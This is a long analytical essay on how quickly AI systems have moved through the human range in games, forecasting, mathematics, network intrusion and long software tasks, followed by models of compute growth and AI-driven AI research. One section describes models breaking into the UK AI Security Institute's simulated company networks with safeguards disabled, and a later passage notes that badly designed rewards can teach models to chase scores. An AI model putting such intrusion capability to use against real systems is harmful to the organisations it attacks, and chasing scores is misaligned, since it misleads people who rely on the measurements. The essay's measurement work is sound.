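People remained useful in chess after machines had beaten the champion. In 1998 Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust and which lines to examine further. At a similar tournament in 2014, mixed teams won 53 games and unaided programs won 42, though this raw count is weak evidence about which side was stronger.

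Teams of humans and chess programs probably stayed ahead of programs alone for 15 to 20 years after Deep Blue's victory, including most of a decade in which programs already had higher ratings than any human. No single match ended the teams' advantage, but programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move. In top correspondence chess, where players may use programs, almost every game is a draw.

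The American Academy of Ophthalmology reported a similar result in medicine. In the study, ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 images for diabetic retinopathy, and doctors working with an algorithm did better than either the doctors or the algorithm alone. A crossing time compares the machine alone with the person alone, so it doesn't measure how long people can keep improving the machine's work.

### Forecasting

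Between 2024 and 2026, language models entered or crossed the top of the human range in several kinds of work. The cleanest comparison comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where ten professional forecasters and the best AI bots predict the same events without seeing each other's answers. Metaculus combines each side's forecasts and scores the two teams against each other, where zero means they did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score for every season in which the two teams competed.

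| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question to 0.26 in about a year. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The measured speed of the fall again depends on the starting point. From the end of 2024, the lead fell by less than nine points in over a year and a half. The early scores are noisy, and the bots may not have got any worse in the first half of 2025, but the drop between that period and spring 2026 is too large to be noise.

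The result applies to a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, and six placed in the top ten, down from nine in the spring. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass its professionals by the middle of 2027.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, allows the crossing to be measured from a lower starting point. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, language models were more accurate than the median member of the public by October 2025 but still trailed superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One ranked above them on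 questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, so a machine gains less from being able to look up base rates. The human baseline is the weak point in this comparison, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since.

Machines seem to have closed the gap with human forecasters by doing more research per question. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster, estimates that a model can do in half an hour the analysis that would take him a week. He thought AI was far behind in 2025 and close a year later, and he now thinks people often substitute judgement for analysis they have no time to do. He adds that top forecasters already use AI for research, which makes unaided human skill harder to measure. The same is true in chess, where Carlsen's record may owe something to what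 he learned from programs. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems, written by mathematicians, that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. The best models then solved fewer than 2 percent. In 2025 Epoch AI gave eight teams of mathematicians four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 of the problems. The average team solved 19 percent, and 35 percent were solved by at least one team. One of OpenAI's smaller models scored 22 percent. By September 2026 the best score on FrontierMath was 94 percent, according to the writer Benjamin Todd.

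The teams had only an afternoon, so their results are weak evidence of how well specialists would do with months to work. The people who wrote the problems knew the answers, so even a perfect score would not put AI beyond the best people.

Open problems avoid this second difficulty because nobody has solved them. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

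AI systems first reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. They took 16 months to go from the level of the world's best school students to helping prove a result that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. One proof doesn't show how often AI systems can solve such problems. The best mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking, and neither the Olympiad nor a list of famous conjectures measures that skill. A person and a machine produced the proof together, and we don't yet know how long mathematicians will keep adding something, as chess players did.

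### Breaking into computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into computer systems. In 2023, models completed fewer than 9 percent of apprentice-level tasks. By 2025 they completed about 50 percent, and one model had completed a task that calls for up to ten years of experience, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

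In 2026 AI models quickly defeated the institute's simulated company networks. In April Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones, a network with a complicated but deliberately planted way in. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* compares this with the results the institute published on December 1 for Zero Energy, a much harder network with no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute had expected that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

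The models had to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the best-protected part of the network. They started without login details or hints. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in earlier tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for passwords. No security team was watching, and a router fault let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

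Calculating a crossing time requires a human score, but the published results only compare models with other models. Experts spent five months designing and building the Zero Energy network, but building a network is a different job from breaking into one. The results show very fast progress at a skilled level, but not when, or whether, the models passed the best human attackers.

### The length of software tasks

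For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled professionals on tasks, mostly in software, and ran each model on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long professionals take on tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish such tasks in minutes.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
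| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 to 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

Most of this series comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the figure for Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

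Equal multiples on this scale can represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length again. The time horizon rose tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, mostly within the 2-to-30-minute range. It then rose about eighteenfold in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, or more than sevenfold at the bottom of the confidence interval, and all of that rise was above 30 minutes. Fithian's correction therefore makes the earlier progress look less impressive and the recent progress more impressive.

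No time horizon marks the top of the human range, because people can work on a single program for years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be. An employee who already knew the code would be quicker, so a task that METR lists at twelve hours may take an employee much less time.

Success rates are lower on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. GPT-5 had reached about 46 percent on METR's tasks in August 2025. The two sets of tasks are only roughly comparable, but if they were equivalent, performance on real work would be a little over a year behind performance on METR's tests.

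METR has also tried measuring what people and AI can achieve on the same budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first results, from July 2026. Volunteers have been competing since 2024 to train a small language model as fast as possible and have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that each further 1 percent improvement now costs about $2,500 of human work. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. The best two achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent, and the older ones achieved none. On this one task, AI was cheaper than people only for small improvements, with budgets below $3,300 at most.

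### Old and new crossings together

| Task | Starting point | End point | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner's rating, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Chess, late start | First tournament win over a grandmaster, 1988 | Beats the champion, 1997 | 9 years |
| Draughts | Beats novices, 1956 | Level with the champion, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Better than beginners, 1987 or earlier | Beats the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
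| Go, late start | Beats the European champion, October 2015 | Beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 5 months |
| StarCraft | Beats a new player, 1998 | Beats a strong professional, 2018 | About 21 years |
| Limit poker | Better than average, 1997 | Practically unbeatable, 2015 | 18 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below experts, 1996 | Level with experts, 2016 | 20 years |
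| Forecasting, Metaculus | 20 points behind professionals, spring 2025 | 0.26 points behind, summer 2026 | About 1 year |
| Forecasting, ForecastBench | Above the median member of the public, by October 2025 | Level with superforecasters, July 2026 | 9 months or more |
| Mathematics | Olympiad gold-medal score, July 2025 | Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician, November 2026 | 16 months |
| Simulated networks | Planted way in, April 2026 | No planted way in, December 2026 | 8 months, no human mark |
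| Software tasks | 4 minutes, March 2023 | About 12 hours, February 2026 | About 3 years, no upper human mark |

The recent durations are much shorter than the old ones, but most of them start high in the human range, and that part took only five months in Go. Hacking can be compared more fairly with the full crossings because its record starts lower. Models failed more than nine in ten apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and broke into Zero Energy in 2026. If the best human attackers are no better than that, the crossing took about three years, as it did for ImageNet. That is roughly ten times faster than the 30 to 50 years it took in the classic board games.

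### What the crossing times leave out

All these tasks can be scored. A game has a winner, a forecast comes true or doesn't, and a computer can check a proof. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic because a program marks the answers, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely short and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR itself lists most of these differences from real-world tasks.

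Realism is only part of the bias, because developers can also use the same automatic scores to train models by reinforcement learning. AI therefore improves fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's first results on more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

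Leaving out unfinished crossings biases the table in the same direction. A skill gets a duration only once AI has reached the top of the human range, or nearly. Robots have been clumsy for decades and are still worse than people at most manual work, so dexterity has no end date and isn't in the table. When it is added, it may well be one of the longest entries. The average of the completed crossings is therefore too short as a guide to all skills, just as the average age at death of those in a school's class of 1980 who have already died underestimates how long its members will live.

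Once a model solves nearly everything on a test, further improvement hardly changes its score, and the date it passed the best person becomes guesswork. METR's older tasks are already saturated in this way, and FrontierMath may soon be.

How long a program took to cross the human range also depended on how fast hardware improved. Grace estimated that each doubling of hardware added 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program. If hardware doubled every two years, it doubled about 24 times in the 49 years chess programs took to cross the human range, which added roughly 700 to 1,500 of the 2,100 points. Better programming added the rest. If hardware had doubled every six months, the same 24 doublings would have taken 12 years. A forecaster therefore can't apply the old durations to a period in which developers add computing much faster.

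None of these measures captures general ability. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other domains, including self-driving and everyday computer use. It found similar growth across domains, but the length of tasks AI could complete varied widely. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to span several powers of ten. Even within AI research at OpenAI, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

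The older crossings were separate events, since a better chess program did not improve draughts programs, but the recent ones are connected. GPT-6.2 Astra solves very hard mathematical problems and also broke into Zero Energy, and most of the forecasting bots are built on general language models. A single advance in these models can shorten several crossings at once, so the short durations since 2024 are closer to one observation than to five. These are also the first crossings in which one kind of system has moved through many human ranges together, as a takeoff would require.

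## Growth in computing and in the number of AI workers

The crossing times above compare one program with one person, or one team with another. Total research effort also depends on the number of researchers, and AI can grow in number far faster than people can. Each human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, while a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow. So even if models stopped improving once one matched a good researcher, AI's share of the world's research could go from small to overwhelming within a few years.

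### Twenty-five times a year

The best-known estimate of this growth comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply several trends together.

1. Developers were increasing the computing used in leading training runs by about 4.5 times a year.
2. Better algorithms reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by about 3 times a year. Multiplying the two gives 13.5, so effective training compute was growing more than tenfold a year.
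3. Developers can use those gains to make a model of the same quality cheaper to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the cost per copy falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022 GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and less than three years later a model with a better exam score cost about four cents, 500 times less.
4. The computing available for running models, called inference compute, was growing about 2.5 times a year.
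5. Ten times 2.5 is 25, so developers could run 25 times as many copies each year.

The number of human researchers grows by at most 4 percent a year. The calculation assumes that research keeps a constant share of inference compute and that every gain goes into more copies rather than better ones. It also leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as giving a model tools or teaching it to reason at length. Anthropic had informally estimated that these were worth another factor of 3 a year, which would raise the total to 75.

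Newer measurements hardly change the result. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6.

| Growth per year | MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| Algorithms | 3 times | no new figure |
| Effective training compute | over 10 times | about 15 times, if algorithms still improve 3 times |
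| Inference compute | 2.5 times | 2.5 times, for all AI chips sold per quarter |

The last row compares slightly different quantities. Epoch AI counts new chips, including those used for training, whereas the calculation depends on the total stock available for running models. But when sales grow at a steady rate, the stock soon grows at the same rate.

The figure for algorithms is the oldest of these and probably the least reliable. In December 2026 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he credited many recent gains to better algorithms. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Those Claude models came out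 three years or more later and used less than five times as much computing, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have meant at least 125 times as much. This compares models from two different companies, but it suggests that a factor of 3 a year for algorithms is now too low.

### From a tenth of human effort to ten times it

Suppose AI contributes a tenth as much research effort as people do. To contribute ten times as much as people, its effort has to grow by a factor of 100. This takes log(100) ÷ log(*g*) years, where *g* is the factor by which AI's effort grows each year.

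| Growth per year | From a tenth to parity | From a tenth to ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 25 times | 9 months | 17 months |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 5 times | 17 months | 2 years 10 months |
| 2.5 times | 2 years 6 months | 5 years |

Growth in the number of human researchers adds only about a week to the fastest case. If the number of AI researchers grew 25-fold each year, the hundred thousand in the earlier example would match the number of human researchers after 17 months and reach a hundred times that number after another 17 months.

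MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer lower scenarios. In a moderate one, which allows for limits on electric power and has no software feedback loop, AI research effort grows about 12-fold a year, and the hundredfold increase takes 22 months. Their conservative scenario assumes training runs can no longer grow once AI reaches parity. Efficiency then improves 2.5-fold a year and inference compute doubles each year, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year.

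In the bottom row of the table, only the number of chips grows, and models get neither better nor cheaper to run. AI's total effort still rises from a tenth of human effort to ten times human effort in five years. For this rise to take a decade, AI's total effort would have to grow by less than 60 percent a year, far below the recent growth in chips alone. This is a strong reason to expect AI's total effort to stay close to that of humans only briefly, provided that copies can do the work and there are enough of them to start with.

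### Why 25 may be too high

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from cheaper training to cheaper copies. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse derive a rule that implies smaller savings, based on research showing that language models train most efficiently when developers increase model size and training data together. Under this rule, a fourfold gain in effective training compute only halves the cost of running a model of a given quality. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the cost per copy would fall by a factor of about 4 each year, and the number of copies would grow about tenfold.

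The fall in prices looks like better evidence, but part of it reflects cheaper chips, which the growth in inference compute already includes. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar has bought 49 percent more chip performance each year since 2023. Removing that from a tenfold yearly fall in price leaves a factor of about 7, which, multiplied by the growth in inference compute, gives roughly 17 times as many copies each year. Some of the fall may also come from companies accepting lower profits. Growth of 10 to 17 times a year therefore seems easier to defend than 25 times. At that rate, the hundredfold increase would take between 20 months and two years.

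In 2025, a cognitive science researcher objected that the calculation credits AI with each year's better hardware and software but counts only the number of human researchers, even though their tools also improve every year. The objection is correct, but it changes the result only slightly. Even if better tools doubled what each human researcher could do every year, which is much faster than anything in the history of science, 25-fold annual growth would still take AI from a tenth of human effort to ten times it in about 22 months.

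The same critic argued that the rates depend on each other. If algorithms stopped improving, investors would buy fewer chips, so a slowdown in one factor could spread to the rest. Many technologies also improve quickly at first and then slow down. The cost of reading a genome, for example, fell quickly and then more slowly. One of the essay's authors agreed that nobody can simply assume the trends will continue, but replied that computing for pretraining had already grown about a hundred-million-fold since the invention of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Someone who knew only this history, he said, should expect the growth to stop somewhere within a wide range ahead. I find the critic's point about dependence more serious than the one about tools, because it makes the slow scenarios more likely than they would be if the factors varied independently.

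### Many copies and better minds

The simplest objection to counting copies is that a gain in ability can be worth more than a vast gain in numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this argument using a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four strong players. Similarly, a million copies of a mediocre mathematician might never prove what one great mathematician could. In forecasting, the Metaculus team of all 274 bots did far worse than the team of the ten best.

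AI copies doing research at the same time also duplicate some of one another's work. Economists often model this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. With a power of 0.75, which MacAskill and Moorhouse use, a hundred times as many researchers produce only about 32 times as much progress in a given year. Producing a hundred times as much would require about 460 times as many copies, which would take 23 months if the number of copies grew 25-fold each year. With a power of 0.5, it would require 10,000 times as many copies and take nearly three years.

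MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that developers do not have to use their gains to run more copies. They can run fewer, smarter models or let each copy think for longer, and they will choose whatever produces most. Most users already prefer models close to the frontier to much cheaper older ones, which suggests that quality is usually worth more than quantity. On this view, growth in the number of copies is a lower bound on growth in AI research effort. But this holds only while better models are available. If model quality stalled, which is when copying matters most, developers would have to rely on numbers, and the objection from the Kasparov game would apply in full.

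### Work that has to wait

Adding more researchers cannot speed up some research. A training run has to finish before anyone can study the result, and a drug trial lasts as long as the disease takes to respond. The tasks AI cannot do also limit how much it can speed up one person's work. If AI did a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster, she would get only about 25 percent more done.

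MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version of this objection that is much more damaging than duplicated effort. In this version, the copies first do all the work that many can share, so each further copy has less to do, and progress grows only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. In their example, multiplying research effort by ten million makes technology advance about 13 times as fast as now. They concede that on this model it is no longer clear that a century's progress would happen in a decade, especially since ideas also get harder to find.

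This objection can be partly answered. AI can run faster than a brain, so it can finish its thinking sooner even when the steps of a task must be done in order. A large number of AI workers can also choose experiments more carefully and learn more from old data. These advantages help most in mathematics and software, and least in research that depends on slow natural processes. AI research effort would still overtake human effort as quickly as before, but discoveries may not speed up as much. For example, AI could do a hundred times as much thinking about a disease as all human scientists and still have to wait for the same trial.

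### The price of frontier work

The 500-fold fall in price applied to a model that could match GPT-3.5 on an exam. A small model can do that without matching GPT-3.5 on everything else. Research needs frontier models, which may use an enormous amount of computing for each task. In METR's contest to speed up the training of a small language model, AI was cheaper than people only on small budgets.

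The first AI able to do a researcher's whole job might therefore be too expensive to copy widely. If it cost a hundred times a researcher's salary, it would take two years to match that salary if its price fell tenfold a year, and more than three if its price fell fourfold a year. AI would then match humans in total effort well after matching them in skill. This delay doesn't lengthen the time AI takes to go from a tenth of human effort to ten times it, which depends only on how fast the number of copies grows once there are many of them. During the delay, developers would probably have built models that were better than the researcher.

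### Whether computing can keep growing

Growth in chip sales has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since. Training compute has also grown partly because companies train models for longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, frontier models would reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless developers bought chips faster to compensate.

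OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry because most AI chips belong to others. As their share of chips rises, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on how many chips the world makes. Spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year. Chip factories and power supplies also limit growth.

A slowdown of this kind has happened before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less computing for pretraining than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had used roughly a hundred times more than the one before. Epoch AI's Josh You explained that a hundredfold increase every two years would require ten times as much capacity each year, which he called unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, since it requires only about a fivefold increase each year. OpenAI also had cheaper ways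 to improve its models at the time. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite its smaller pretraining run, so training compute had become a poor guide to capability.

### Measuring capability on one scale

Forecasters therefore increasingly track capability itself. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it stays useful after models reach the top scores on individual tests. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year.

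The AI Futures Project uses the index to connect computing with forecasts. In the August 2026 version of its model, the leading AI scores 161 points and gains 15 a year. Every tenfold increase in effective compute in the model adds the same number of points, about 13 if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The forecasters also found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and they use this relationship as one way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive.

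This is somewhat circular, because calculating how much computing a better algorithm saves requires first choosing a measure of capability. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, and adds that it is increasingly doubtful whether a single quantity called training compute determines what a model can do.

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues infer that each additional point must recently have sped up AI research by more than the point before it, so a steady rise in the index could go with a growing effect on the world. Public information also lags behind what the laboratories have. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could still believe the pace of progress had not changed apart from one jump, but that its unreleased models rule this out.

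### Perplexity

Developers can also measure a model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen, before they train it for any particular task. Perplexity expresses this loss as a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 3 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Loss falls fairly predictably as effective compute grows, and it can still show improvement after models answer nearly all of a benchmark's questions correctly.

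In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the log-perplexity of its models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics, one after another. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1. Pachocki expects more new abilities at around 0.7 but does not know what they will be. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier levels either.

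Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with his company's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a markedly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to Pachocki's proposal to base a limit on AI development on it.

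His main objection is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. The figures below, from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), compare OpenAI's models on loss and on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

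o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. At 14 points a year, that is more than a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 and was much less capable, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show a smaller gap of the same kind, rising from 130 to 140 points with nearly identical losses.

Kaplan also warns that companies would find ways around the measure once a limit depended on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give every Z in the test text a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. Finally, Kaplan worries that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement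 learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Both problems arise when loss is used as a target, and they matter less for someone who only wants to know how fast AI is improving.

Comparing companies is harder because they test their models on different text and divide it into tokens differently. OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. Pachocki adds that text is never fully predictable, so loss has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Near the floor, a small improvement in loss could mean a large improvement in ability.

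If the curve is roughly right, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Over those almost three years, the length of software tasks that AI could complete grew from minutes to hours. Reinforcement learning was driving this progress, so someone who followed only pretraining would have thought that AI had stalled in the middle of the human range. Pretraining loss has also fallen steeply since GPT-5.3. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-running research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to AI's own contribution.

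## Models of progress once AI does AI research

In his argument for an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good explained why AI could speed up its own development, but not by how much. Better AI does more research, but ideas also get harder to find, so each further improvement tends to take more research than the last. For example, AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and can't gain from doing it again.

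Many models of AI-driven AI research hold the number of chips fixed to test whether the software feedback loop alone could keep AI progress accelerating. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat this software-driven acceleration as the classic form of an intelligence explosion. In other forms, AI would also design better chips or build more of them.

### When progress accelerates

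The answer depends on how many times software performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, a number usually written as *r*. Software performance here means the amount of AI work a given set of chips can do. Suppose AI does all the research, so the research done each month is proportional to software performance.

1. To double software performance, cumulative research effort has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>.
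2. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much effort as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research per month.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2, or 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>, times as long as the one before.

Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. The table shows how long software efficiency takes to double ten times, which is about a thousandfold gain. With chips fixed, the first doubling takes six months, slightly faster than the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation.

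| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last, chips fixed | Ten doublings, chips fixed | Ten doublings, chips growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months | 18 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 23 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years | 3 years 6 months |

With a fixed supply of chips, the slowest case takes 16 times as long as the fastest. If the supply keeps growing at the recent rate of chip sales, the slowest case takes only three and a half times as long. If *r* is below 1, software alone cannot keep progress accelerating, but progress can still be very fast while companies keep adding chips.

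These times also depend on how much AI speeds up research at the start. If automating research cut the first doubling from six months to one, ten doublings with fixed chips would take about three months at *r* = 2 and four and a half years at *r* = 0.7.

Nobody knows how many doublings separate the best human from superintelligence, but Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations allows a rough estimate. If the best person is five standard deviations above the median professional and superintelligence begins at fifteen, as in the earlier illustration, the gap is about 28 doublings. The size of the gap matters far less if progress accelerates strongly. With chips fixed, the 18 doublings beyond the first ten add less than a month at *r* = 2 and 15 months at *r* = 1.2. At *r* = 0.7, all 28 doublings take nearly 6,000 years.

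The formula cannot hold forever. At *r* = 2 it implies infinitely many doublings in under 21 months, but software improvements must eventually reach the limit of what a chip can do.

### Estimating *r* from past progress

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If cumulative effort doubled three times while efficiency doubled four times, *r* would be 4/3. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes from such evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, which requires *r* above 1.

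The central estimate in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) is about 1.2. They look mainly at how quickly the computing needed for a given level of performance has fallen. They then raise the estimate, because better algorithms also let developers build more capable AI with the same computing.

Estimates of *r* from this history may be too high for a world where the number of chips stays fixed. While the number of researchers was growing, companies were also buying far more chips for experiments, and some of the gains may have come from those chips.

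Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to measuring research effort as a single quantity, because doing so assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a great one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks.

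Efficiency alone is not enough, because the tasks that only people can do eventually limit research output, even with unlimited chips. In Tadepalli's formula, with his value for how easily one research task can replace another, that limit is about six times the output of the human staff when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do nine tenths. Capability alone is not enough either, since research output would only double if AI could do every task but the chips supplied only as much labour as the existing staff.

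Progress accelerates only if the returns to research exceed 1 for both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates from recent data that the returns are 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerated without extra chips or staff in 49 percent of his simulations.

The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons, so it probably shares their bias towards tasks that a computer can score automatically. But the capability estimate could fall by two thirds and still be above 1, so the efficiency estimate matters more. If the efficiency estimate of 1.07 is right and efficiency is the only constraint, ten doublings with fixed chips take about four years. At the ends of the estimate's interval, they take 17 months or almost 1,800 years.

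In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate indefinitely even though AI never does quite all AI research, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough. So his work also weakens the common assumption that acceleration has to wait until AI can do all AI research.

### Automating coding

The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed. It follows the leading AI company from today to superintelligence and includes growth in the company's supply of chips. The path has three stages, and the same equations apply throughout.

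The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. In December 2025, the forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizons to the level they thought this milestone would require. They adjusted for slower future growth in chips and staff, AI's help with research, and the chance that each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the last.

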